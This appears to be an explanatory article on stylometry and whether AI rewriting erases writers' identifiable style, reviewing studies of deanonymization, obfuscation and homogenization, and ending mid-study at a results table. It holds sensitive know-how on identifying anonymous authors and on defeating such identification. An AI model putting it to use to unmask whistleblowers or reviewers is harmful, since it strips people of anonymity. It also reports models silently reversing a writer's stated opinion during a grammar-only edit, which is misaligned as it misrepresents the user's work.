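# Will AI writing assistance homogenize prose enough to restore anonymity?

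## How writing gives its author away

Stylometry measures writing style through countable features, such as the frequency of common words or short letter sequences. Historians use it to work out who wrote disputed documents, and courts in Britain and the United States have heard it as evidence. It depends on people writing differently from each other even when they share a subject and genre. A whistleblower can hide their name and network address but still leave a recognisable style, and someone who has other texts by the same person may be able to connect the texts to each other. Researchers use the term deanonymization for linking an unsigned or pseudonymous text or account to a person or to another account.

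Many people now write with the help of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In light AI rewriting, the model corrects the grammar of a person's text; in heavy rewriting, it rephrases the text throughout. In post-editing, the model writes a draft and the person revises it. If millions of people use the same few assistants, their styles may become more alike, which researchers call homogenization, and stylometrists would have less to measure. Whether styles become alike enough to make unsigned text anonymous again depends on which features of a text identify its writer.

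### Idiolect

Linguists use the word idiolect for the recurring habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation that distinguish one person's writing. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) writes that authorship analysis assumes that each person has a distinctive idiolect and that its features recur steadily enough across that person's texts to allow comparison. An AI assistant could undermine the first assumption by making different people sound the same, or the second by making a person's assisted writing unlike their unassisted writing.

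A single writing habit rarely identifies anyone. Coulthard (2004), in *Author identification, idiolect and linguistic uniqueness*, measured shared vocabulary and phrases, and traced uniqueness to what linguists call co-selection, a combination of choices that are each unremarkable but that hardly anyone else would make together. The standard example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed and injured people in the United States with home-made bombs and had a manifesto printed in the newspapers. Twelve items, including common ones such as *at any rate*, *clearly* and *presumably*, tied the manifesto to his other writings.

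The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2012), in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, gives the choice between *since* and *because* as an example of a weak clue to authorship. The words are nearly interchangeable, but people use them in different proportions. The ratio in a text typically gives less than one bit of information about its author, when one full bit would halve the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, because 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072. A few dozen weak habits could supply that if they were independent, but in practice habits overlap, so a searcher needs a good many more.

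Linguists agree less about why idiolects exist. The forensic linguist Andrea Nini proposed in 2023 that people build sentences from stored chunks, ranging from letter clusters to whole phrases, rather than one word at a time, and that everyone has a different stock of chunks because everyone has heard and read different things. If so, heavy AI rewriting would replace the writer's chunks with the model's. Wright reports in *Stylistics versus Statistics* that other linguists consider idiolect too abstract to help in real cases. The popular comparison with a fingerprint is also misleading, because a fingerprint is complete every time, while a text shows only some of its author's habits, especially when it is as short as a threatening letter, which often has fewer than a hundred words.

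Stylometrists mostly avoid this dispute. They choose features, count them, and check how often the counts identify the right author in collections whose authors are already known. *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution* (Johnson and Wright, 2014), for instance, uses 63,369 emails by 176 employees of the energy company Enron.

### How stylometrists measure style

The simplest method is to count function words, the small grammatical words such as *of*, *by* and *upon* that appear whatever the subject. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) applied it to the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the American Constitution. Twelve of the essays were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison, whose styles were so similar that their sentences averaged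 34.55 and 34.59 words. Words tied to a subject didn't help, since any author uses *war* more often in an essay about armies. But Hamilton used *upon* about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

Hamilton used *upon* about six times per 2,000 words, and Madison about once per 6,000. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, the chance that a 2,000-word essay never uses the word is 0.25% for Hamilton and 72% for Madison. Its absence from a disputed essay of that length therefore favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace also ran their calculations with a distribution that lets a writer's rate vary between essays, which gives smaller odds. They combined the odds from thirty words, then reduced the result to allow for their approximations. The final odds favoured Madison for all twelve disputed essays, with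 the weakest case, No. 55, at 80 to 1. The two were surprised that common words like *to*, *of* and *by* contributed more to the odds than rare, distinctive ones.

TIME magazine's 1962 story on the result ended by suggesting that Hamilton might have written the essays and Madison, editing them, struck out every *upon*. Even one such edit can shift the odds. A book edition of the papers dropped one *upon* from No. 58, which raised the odds for Madison about sixteenfold, though with the word restored they were still roughly four million to one before deductions. Mosteller and Wallace thought the editing story unlikely, because Madison would have had to revise Hamilton's text enormously to bring all the word rates into line with his own. Few human editors would go to that trouble, but a language model told to rephrase a letter throughout does it in seconds, so TIME's doubt matters more now than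 it did then.

For larger sets of candidate authors, many stylometrists use Delta, a measure John Burrows introduced in 2002. As Mikros describes it, Delta expresses each author's rate for each of the most frequent words as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then averages the gaps between the disputed text and each candidate. The candidate with the smallest average gap is the best match.

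Counting pairs and triples of letters as well as words picks up spellings, word endings and typing habits that whole-word counts miss. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, turned each passage of about 500 words into 557 numbers. Of these, 403 were frequencies of function words, and the rest covered single letters, common letter pairs and triples, punctuation, parts of speech and a few measures of word length and vocabulary. They used passages by known authors to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell one author's numbers from another's, and then used it to assign new passages to authors.

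Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested this approach on 100,000 blogs in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. They took a few posts, typically three, from one blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program rank every blog as a possible source. The program ranked the right blog first in about 20% of trials, compared with a 1 in 100,000 chance for a blind guess, and in the top 20 in about 35%. When the researchers let it abstain in doubtful cases, more than 80% of the names it gave were right, but it made only half as many correct identifications. Matching two different blogs by the same person was harder, and Narayanan put the success rate there at about 12%. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, had the same difficulty when the known texts came from one kind of site and the unsigned text from another.

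Those blog authors were not trying to hide. Brennan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could conceal their authorship by deliberately changing how they write, which researchers call obfuscation. They recruited 45 writers online, collected at least 6,500 words of existing formal prose from each, and asked each for a new 500-word passage in a disguised style. Participants knew little about stylometry and spent about an hour on the task. Recognition fell from over 95% to roughly the level of random guessing. Many of the writers said afterwards that they had "dumbed down" their prose with shorter sentences and fewer descriptive words. Machine translation into another language and back, the automatic alternative at the time, protected people much less.

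The experiment may have overstated the effect because it had no control group, as Wang, Juola and Riddell pointed out when they repeated it in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022). The disguised passages described the writer's neighbourhood, while the reference texts were essays and reports, so the change of subject and genre alone could account for part of the drop.

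All of these figures are historical baselines. The writers worked without language models, and so did the people trying to identify them.

Newer tools use a neural network instead of hand-picked features. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an authorship embedding, so that texts by one author lie close together and texts by different authors lie further apart. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced one such model, LUAR, in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They trained it on comments by a million Reddit users. Each training step took two bundles of comments from each of 128 users and adjusted the network so that the 512 numbers it computed for each bundle became more similar for the same user and less similar for different users. LUAR appears throughout the research on AI rewriting. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual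 Authors?* (2026) compares six embedding models, four of which are versions of it.

The authorship model LUAR placed the right author among its top eight matches 66% of the time for Reddit users who were not in its training data. The same model scored 69% on Amazon product reviews but 42% on fan fiction, and a version trained on Amazon reviews scored 24% on Reddit. LUAR's developers concluded that such models are not universal, and *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that LUAR still performs markedly worse when the kind of text changes.

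A network trained to tell authors apart could be learning what they write about rather than how they write. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues tested this in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) by training versions of the model on text with all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of all words, blanked out. In most tests performance dropped only a little, so the model must rely largely on style. The researchers doubted, though, that content can be removed completely. Any remaining reliance on content matters here because an assistant that rephrases a text but keeps its subject leaves that part of the signal in place.

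Length matters at least as much as the choice of tool. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested how well LUAR could distinguish pairs of blog posts by the same author from pairs by different authors. With single posts, its AUC was 0.76, meaning that it scored a same-author pair higher than a different-author pair 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Pooling five posts raised the AUC to 0.96.

### Attribution, verification and linking

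*Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) defines authorship attribution as picking the author of an unknown text from a set of known authors. The set is closed when the searcher can be sure that it includes the true author, as Mosteller and Wallace could with Hamilton and Madison, and open when the author may be absent. If the author is absent, a program that always names its best match will name an innocent person every time.

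Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether a particular person wrote a text. The usual method with an embedding is to attribute two texts to the same author if the distance between them is below a cut-off. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) used the median distance between all pairs of training texts as the cut-off in its experiments. Lowering the cut-off wrongly implicates fewer people but misses more true authors.

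Account linking identifies accounts that belong to the same person, such as a professional profile and a pseudonymous forum account, or two pseudonymous accounts. It is authorship verification repeated over an enormous number of account pairs.

### What a large crowd does to a match

Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts one candidate in 10,000. With only one suspect, a match looks like strong evidence. But a search of 100,000 people would produce about ten false matches, plus the true author if the matcher catches that person. Linking accounts to each other produces even more errors, because 100,000 accounts form about five billion pairs, and the same error rate would yield about half a million false links.

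Recall is the share of true matches that a system finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are correct. If the matcher finds the true author nine times in ten, its recall is 90%. Searches of 100,000 people would then return, on average, 0.9 correct names for every ten wrong ones, a precision of about 8%.

Brennan and colleagues imagine that Alice publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at her company. Her boss, Bob, can tell that one of his roughly 100 employees wrote it. If he uses the same matcher, he can expect one false match in every hundred searches, so a match is right about 99% of the time. Alice's prose and the software are the same in both cases.

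A text's anonymity set is the group of people who, on the available evidence, could have written it. The search of 100,000 people cut that set to about eleven. This doesn't prove that any one of them wrote the text, but a determined searcher can investigate eleven people by hand, which is why Narayanan and colleagues counted the top-20 figure as a success.

Homogenization would raise the matcher's error rate. If AI rewriting made everyone's prose so similar that the matcher wrongly accepted one candidate in 100, the search of 100,000 people would return about a thousand false matches, and the author of an unsigned text would be close to anonymous among them. At Bob's company, the same error rate would leave Alice and, on average, one colleague as candidates.

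### What else identifies a writer

Style is only one of four things that can reveal an author, and AI rewriting need not touch the others.

Content is the most obvious clue to who wrote a text. It includes the facts the text contains, the topics it keeps returning to and the opinions it expresses. Bob narrowed the candidates to his own staff without measuring anything. Narayanan mentions the once-anonymous blog Washingtonienne, whose author almost certainly lived in or near Washington. A good assistant preserves a draft's meaning, so it also preserves these clues unless the writer asks it to remove them.

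Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include an author's published work. A model trained on a columnist's articles may be able to name the columnist from a new paragraph, even if the searcher has no writing samples to compare it with. The risk is lower for people who have published little under their own names.

Records outside the text can also identify its author, such as the account that posted it, a payment, a network address or login times. Wang (2025), in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models*, recounts a lawsuit over such records. Machine Zone, a mobile game company, sued the unknown author of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and asked the courts to make Glassdoor hand over identifying details. A trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed the decision. The records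 stayed private, but the review was public, and Wang thinks the reviewer was lucky that Machine Zone did not try comparing it with the reports, memos and emails it had from its own staff.

AI assistants can add evidence of who wrote a text as well as remove it. Pasting a draft into an online assistant creates another record, held by the company that runs the assistant. The output may contain a watermark, a statistical or hidden mark that can be used later to check where the text came from. Even without one, an AI-text detector, which judges whether a language model wrote or rewrote a text, may flag it. Neither identifies the writer, but if only three people in an office use a particular assistant, knowing that a text came from it reduces the number of likely authors.

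Whether AI writing assistance restores anonymity depends on four things. The first is who is searching, since a stranger with a chatbot has far less information than an employer, or than a platform that has login records and is looking for coordinated fake accounts. The second is the number of candidates, which can matter more than the quality of the searcher's tool. The third is the reference texts. A searcher may have a person's old unassisted emails, only prose that has been through the same assistant, or writing of a quite different kind. The fourth is whether the writer needs to protect one text or years of output. One rewritten post might keep too faint a trace of its author for any test to use, but a hundred such posts under one pseudonym could still add up to a match.

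## The study of 880,000 texts: is prose becoming more alike?

An unsigned text is harder to trace if many other people write the way its author does. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven collections to find out whether AI assistants are making people write alike. The researchers tracked how varied writing was before and after ChatGPT appeared, and had language models rewrite older texts to isolate the effect of rewriting. They then tested whether a program could still infer traits such as personality from the rewritten texts, and which words had revealed those traits.

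### Variety before and after ChatGPT

Nearly 780,000 of the texts come from three collections that span the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They are 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in reply to a prompt; 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch; and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before journals publish them. All three collections start in January 2018. The Reddit and arXiv collections end in November 2024, and the Patch collection ends in November 2023.

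The researchers calculated five measures of complexity for each text. Four describe vocabulary: how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same, how unpredictable the word choice is, the ratio of different words to total words, and how many words appear only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a subject and its verb. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across that month's texts, then averaged the five variances. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it falls when texts become more alike in complexity, whether they are all plain or all elaborate.

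Stylometrists identify people by counting other features. Hamilton and Madison could have scored the same on all five measures and still differed in how often they wrote *upon*. The share of distinct words and the number of words used only once also depend on a text's length, so texts from a month when lengths were similar can look less varied even if nobody's style has changed.

To see whether ChatGPT's release made a difference, the researchers fitted a model that separates the earlier trend from any sudden jump at the release and any change in the trend afterwards. They also estimated the share of AI-written texts each month with Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They then used a Granger test to check whether adding this share to past variance improved predictions of later variance.

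| Collection | Variance before the release | Sudden change at the release | Variance afterwards | Did AI use predict later variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detectable | Fell nearly three times as fast | Yes, over 5 months (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detectable | Began to fall | Yes, over 20 months (p = 0.002) |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Began to fall (p = 0.049) | No (p = 0.114) |

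Variance fell after November 2022 in all three collections, which is the study's best evidence that real-world writing has become less varied. Sourati and colleagues also describe an immediate drop when ChatGPT was released, but it appears only in Patch, where AI use did not predict what followed. AI tools spreading gradually through newsrooms are unlikely to have caused a sudden drop. A change in who wrote for Patch or how the site edited articles could explain it at least as well.

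The arXiv abstracts were becoming more alike years before ChatGPT, so something else contributed too. But there is separate evidence that AI added to the trend. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025), an analysis of over a million arXiv abstracts, found that native and non-native English speakers became more alike in the variety of their vocabulary after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if non-native speakers were using it to improve their English. However, the analysis classified authors as native or non-native speakers by the origin of their names, which is bound to mislabel some people.

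The Granger results are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. A Granger test can show that AI use rose before variance fell, but a third factor could have caused both. The Reddit test also looks back 20 months, and only 24 months of data follow ChatGPT's release, so only the last four months have a full 20 months of ChatGPT-era writing before them. The study has no comparison group, because ChatGPT reached almost everyone at once. The researchers also didn't register their analysis plan in advance, so readers can't check whether they chose these measures before seeing the results.

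Binoculars detects text that a model wrote almost entirely, but nobody has established how well it detects a person's draft that a model polished. This could bias the results in either direction. Sourati and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated AI use, and with it the scale of the homogenization. But if Binoculars misses most polished text, the Granger test also relies on monthly shares that poorly reflect how much assistance people were getting.

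### What rewriting changes

The main evidence that AI causes the narrowing comes from experiments that keep the author, subject and date fixed and vary only the rewriting. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise them with plain instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that the variance of the complexity score fell by 21–50%. The largest fall, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories.

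The study's main results cover twelve combinations of model, instruction and collection. Variance fell significantly in ten of them and fell, but not significantly, in one. In the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, it rose by 23%. Because variance is a squared quantity, a fall of 21–50% means that the typical distance between a text and the average shrank by only 11–29%.

Those models are now old, but van Nuenen found in *Voice Under Revision* (2026) that newer ones change prose in the same direction. The experiment used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources that included Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised every story under three instructions: improve it, rewrite it, and improve it while preserving the author's voice. Van Nuenen compared the resulting 2,700 rewrites with the originals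 on thirteen markers of style.

When told to improve the story, all three models shifted each of the thirteen markers in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns by 9% and the share of function words by 8%. Commas rose by 67%, a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%, and the proportion of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Averaged over the markers, GPT-5.4 shifted the stories by 0.60 standard deviations, Claude by 1.29 and Gemini by 1.45. The drop in function words matters most for anonymity because stylometrists have relied on these words since they studied who wrote the Federalist Papers.

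Dropping the word "improve" made no real difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice cut the average change by 32%. It reduced the shifts in emotional vocabulary and word length, which the models increase, by about 55%, but the shifts in first-person pronouns and function words, which they remove, by only 10–15%. In one case the instruction backfired, and Claude turned a plain account of messaging a stranger online into literary prose, with short dramatic fragments the narrator had never used. Even writers who ask to keep their voice therefore lose some of their most telling habits, which helps those who want to stay anonymous.

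Van Nuenen also tested whether a rewritten story could be matched to its original. A program measured the stylistic distance from each rewrite to all 300 originals and picked the nearest. When the models had simply improved the stories, the program found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for a random guess. Burrows's Delta, the word-frequency measure, gave similar results of 15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%, respectively.

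The test was hard for reasons other than the rewriting, so these figures don't establish near-total anonymity. Stylometrists usually want 2,500 to 5,000 words for Delta, but the program compared single stories of about 244 words. Every rewrite had also moved in roughly the same direction, and the program compared raw distances without correcting for this. A searcher who knew that a text had been through Gemini could have Gemini rewrite all the candidates' texts too, then compare the rewrites. Van Nuenen also points out that matching a rewrite to its source is a different task from authorship attribution, which would need several texts from each author.

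The program also looked only at style. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to their originals, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity on a scale where unrelated stories scored 0.22. Anyone who had the original drafts could have matched them to the rewrites by reading them. Someone trying to identify an author rarely has the draft, but may well have other texts in which the same person tells the same story.

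Light edits by AI are not necessarily safer for a writer's style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised by hand after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than about 5%. The models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits only.

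The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did. One measure tracked how far the word frequencies moved from the first draft, with 0 meaning no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 and many of GPT-5-mini's essays scored above 0.7. All three models moved the essays toward the same region of the researchers' map of meanings, where no student's essay had been.

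This result seems to conflict with Sourati and colleagues' finding that rewriting preserved meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95, but a whole text can score high even when the meaning of one sentence is reversed. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An assistant can therefore obscure an author's opinions as well as their style, though people seeking anonymity would not want their opinions changed.

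Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and 45 had no AI. In the first group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves and used the model mainly for information or advice, if at all. Their essays were as varied in meaning as those of the group without AI. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, contained about half as many pronouns, and were 69% more likely to take no side. Heavy users also said the essays sounded less like them.

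The experiment randomized access to the model, not how much people used it. Heavy users chose to rely on it and may have started with weaker opinions or less interest in the task. The comparison with the student essays, where the models worked on drafts that people had already written, is stronger evidence that the models cause much of the shift.

### Inferring traits from polished text

If rewriting removes clues to who a writer is, a classifier should predict the writer's personal traits less accurately. Sourati and colleagues tested this on texts by people whose traits were known: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays with personality scores, 711 reactions to news stories, written by people who had taken an empathy test, and Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had filled in a questionnaire on moral values. They trained classifiers on the original texts, then applied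 them to the three models' rewrites.

Accuracy fell for every trait, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For party affiliation, F1 dropped from 0.664 to 0.591. Random guessing scores 0.490, so the classifier kept 58% of its advantage over guessing. It kept between 48% and 64% of that advantage for gender, personality, empathy and moral values. For age, F1 fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 from guessing.

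The errors also leaned in particular directions. After rewriting, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats, women for men and younger speakers for older ones. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a shift that affects everyone rather than from the clues disappearing. Training the classifiers on rewritten texts, or adjusting their cut-offs, might recover some of the lost accuracy.

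Sourati and colleagues then looked at individual clues. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, and after rewriting the difference was no longer significant. The link between neurotic personalities and negative emotion words remained intact. But some of the clues they list as lost hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which put it below the conventional threshold for significance.

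Predicting a writer's traits is also a poor proxy for identifying the writer. Knowing which of two equal-sized groups someone belongs to gives at most one of the 17 or so bits needed to identify a person among 100,000. Even if a classifier can no longer predict a writer's age, a matcher might still identify the writer from their function words.

### How much writing passes through an assistant

How much anonymity homogenization can provide depends on how many people use an AI assistant, because a writer who polishes their prose with one blends in only with others who do the same.

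In the broadest recent estimate, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages, covering every language, from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They scored all the pages with the AI detector Open Pangram and the English ones with a second detector, Binoculars. They then corrected for the detectors' mistakes using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when nearly all writing was human. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

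The growth is concentrated among the least-linked sites, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. On those sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites. These figures are shares of pages, not people, and they do not distinguish pages written by a model from pages whose authors asked for a few corrections.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) applied Open Pangram to 490,000 English pages from the same archive and produced a much lower estimate. About 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026 showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew counted the pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages their detectors missed or wrongly flagged, which probably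 explains some of the gap. Both found much more AI text on commercial sites than on government and university ones.

Both figures include old pages that nobody has updated for years. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third. But only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that these dated pages are not a random sample of the web. The share is lower in newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%.

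Peer reviews are closer to the cases where anonymity matters, because reviewers usually don't sign them. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the detector Pangram classified over 21% of about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, as AI-generated. The conference prohibited AI-generated reviews, and senior scientists could see reviewers' names, so reviewers had good reason to write their own reviews or at least hide their use of AI.

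Private messages are much harder to sample. Doshi and Li, in *Writing in Symbiosis*, studied public messages on the chat platform Discord and arXiv papers from January 2021 to December 2024. They measured how AI-like the writing had become, not how many messages came from an assistant. They scored each text with two language models, a modern one and one they had trained only on text from before 2022, and calculated how much more predictable the text was to the modern model. A larger difference suggests that the text has features of chatbot-era writing.

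By mid-2023 the gap had widened by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers. By 2024 it was 18% below its peak on Discord and 12% below in the papers. Doshi and Li think writers began to avoid phrases that readers associate with AI. The chatbots also changed over those two years, which could have produced the same pattern.

The researchers also followed 2,100 Discord users who had written enough before and after ChatGPT's release. About 18% had moved toward the AI-like style, 21% had kept a different style, and 41% had changed moderately while writing more about AI. The rest fit none of these groups. If some writers move toward an assistant's style and others don't, the differences between them grow, at least on this measure. So many people in a population can come to write more alike while the population as a whole becomes easier to sort by style.

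### Why less variety can leave writers identifiable

Sourati and colleagues, van Nuenen, and Abdulhai and colleagues all found that AI rewriting makes texts more alike. That doesn't settle whether it makes authors harder to tell apart, because texts vary both between authors and within each author's own work. A feature identifies people well when it varies much more between authors than within one author's texts. Contractions, for example, are a good clue if one person always uses them and another never does, but a poor clue if everyone uses them in some texts and not others.

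A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that a feature follows a bell curve both across authors and across each author's texts. The information one text gives about its author, in bits, is then

½ · log₂(1 + between-author variance / within-author variance).

If both variances are 1, the feature carries half a bit. Forty such independent features carry 20 bits, enough to pick one person out of about a million. The table shows what happens when rewriting changes the variances.

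| Case | Between-author variance | Within-author variance | Total variance | Bits from 40 features | People it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | about 1 million |
| Authors become more alike | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 11.7 | about 3,300 |
| Authors and their own texts both become more alike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | about 1 million |
| Each author becomes more consistent | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 31.7 | about 3.5 billion |

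This idealized illustration ignores the overlap between real features and assumes that the searcher knows each author's average exactly, but it shows why a fall in total variance is hard to interpret. The total falls by 25% in both the second and fourth rows, a drop within the range that Sourati and colleagues found. In one row, the author is hidden in a crowd hundreds of times larger than before, while in the other the author is easier to find than before.

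Their monthly figures and the variances in their rewriting experiment combine differences between authors with differences within each author's work. The other experiments don't separate the two either, because van Nuenen compared individual stories and each participant in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues wrote one essay.

Which row applies depends on how the assistant reduces variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each author has a preferred style, *r*, and the assistant has its own style, *q*. Over repeated use, the author settles on a mixture, (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*, where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. If two authors face the same pressure, the assistant's contribution cancels out when their styles are compared, and the difference between them shrinks to 1 − λ times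 its original size. If λ is 1, everyone writes like the assistant. A λ of about 0.29 would halve the variance between authors, which matches the largest fall that Sourati and colleagues saw.

If the assistant instead pulls every text toward its own style in the same proportion, the differences within each author's work shrink by the same factor as the differences between authors, so the ratio in the formula stays the same. The texts look more uniform to a reader, but a program that measures small differences precisely enough can tell authors apart as well as before. The third row of the table shows this case.

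Rewriting destroys information about authorship when it does something other than pull authors' styles closer together. If an assistant expands every contraction, every author's contraction rate becomes zero and no longer distinguishes them. If it chooses among several phrasings more or less at random, it adds variation unrelated to the author, which raises the within-author variance. Heavy rewriting probably does some of each, which would fit van Nuenen's finding that stories were easiest to match after rewriting by GPT-5.4, which changed them least.

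Thejaswi and colleagues found that retraining a shared assistant on its users' writing shifts their common style without bringing the writers closer together, provided they all conform to the same degree. Assistants that adapt to each user can keep users' styles apart indefinitely. These results come from a model and simulations, not data from real writers. But they suggest that an assistant that learns its user's style, which appeals to people who want to sound like themselves, would be a bad choice for a whistleblower.

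Even when rewriting removes information, a searcher can make up for it with more text. In the second row of the table, halving the between-author variance reduced 20 bits to 11.7. If the searcher has two rewritten texts by the same unknown author, averaging them halves the within-author variance as well, and the total returns to 20 bits. Measuring how much of the ratio of between-author to within-author variance remains after rewriting in practice requires running author identification on the same people's writing before and after an assistant rewrites it.

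## A test of author identification before and after AI rewriting

To find out how much of a writer's identity survives an assistant, researchers can train a program to recognise a group of writers, test it on messages it has not seen, and test it again on the same messages after an assistant has rewritten them. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, did this with bloggers, office workers and journalists. They sum up each comparison in one number, the Idiolect Erasure Rate, or IER:

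IER = accuracy on the original messages − accuracy on the rewritten messages

In one test, a program correctly attributed 163 of 200 original blog posts (81.5%) but only 30 of the same posts after rewriting (15%), an IER of 66.5 percentage points. Because the test compares the same posts before and after, the author and subject stay the same and only the rewriting differs. Malik and Awan stress that the IER depends not only on the assistant but also on the instruction it received, the program that does the identifying, and the people that program has to choose between.

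### The writers, the programs and the assistant

All the texts predate modern chatbots. Malik and Awan set aside 200 informal blog posts for testing, written by 50 people on many subjects, along with 80 emails by 20 Enron employees. They also tested 100 news articles from the Reuters C50 collection, written by 25 journalists who each cover a fixed beat. The news articles serve as a control because knowing an article's subject helps a great deal in identifying its writer.

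The messages average 190 words, and none is longer than 400. The researchers kept shorter messages whole because cutting them lowers accuracy, and because an assistant that receives a fragment tends to fill in the missing part. The programs learned each author's habits from that author's other texts, an average of 119 posts for each blogger. An employer might have that much email from each employee, but a stranger trying to identify who wrote one hostile post usually would not have that much text to work with.

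Malik and Awan used two programs to identify authors. One counts sequences of two to four characters, single words and pairs of words, gives less weight to those that appear in most texts, and learns which counts separate one author from another. The other, the authorship embedding model LUAR, averages the embeddings of an author's known texts into a profile and assigns each test message to the author with the nearest profile.

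To check that LUAR responds to style, the researchers randomly shuffled the words of the texts, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the phrasing. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%, while that of MiniLM, a general-purpose embedding model that mostly captures meaning, fell only from 38.5% to 36%. This suggests that LUAR responds to style but doesn't prove it, since scrambled text is unlike LUAR's training data and could lower its accuracy for that reason alone. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) provides separate evidence that LUAR is a sensible choice. It compared six style models on unassisted writing by 81 people, and a version of LUAR did best, ranking the right author first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

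The main assistant was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that the researchers ran on their own machine. They gave it one of three instructions. The light one was to correct only grammar and spelling, the heavy one was to rewrite the message for clarity and professionalism, and the third was to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice.

### What heavy rewriting removed

The table gives the accuracy of both programs before and after heavy rewriting, next to the accuracy of random guessing.

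| Collection | Guessing | LUAR, originals | LUAR, rewrites | Letters and words, originals | Letters and words, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 81.5% | 15% | 81% | 42.5% |
| Email, 20 authors | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 93.8% | 65% |
| News, 25 authors | 4% | 71% | 70% | 91% | 81% |

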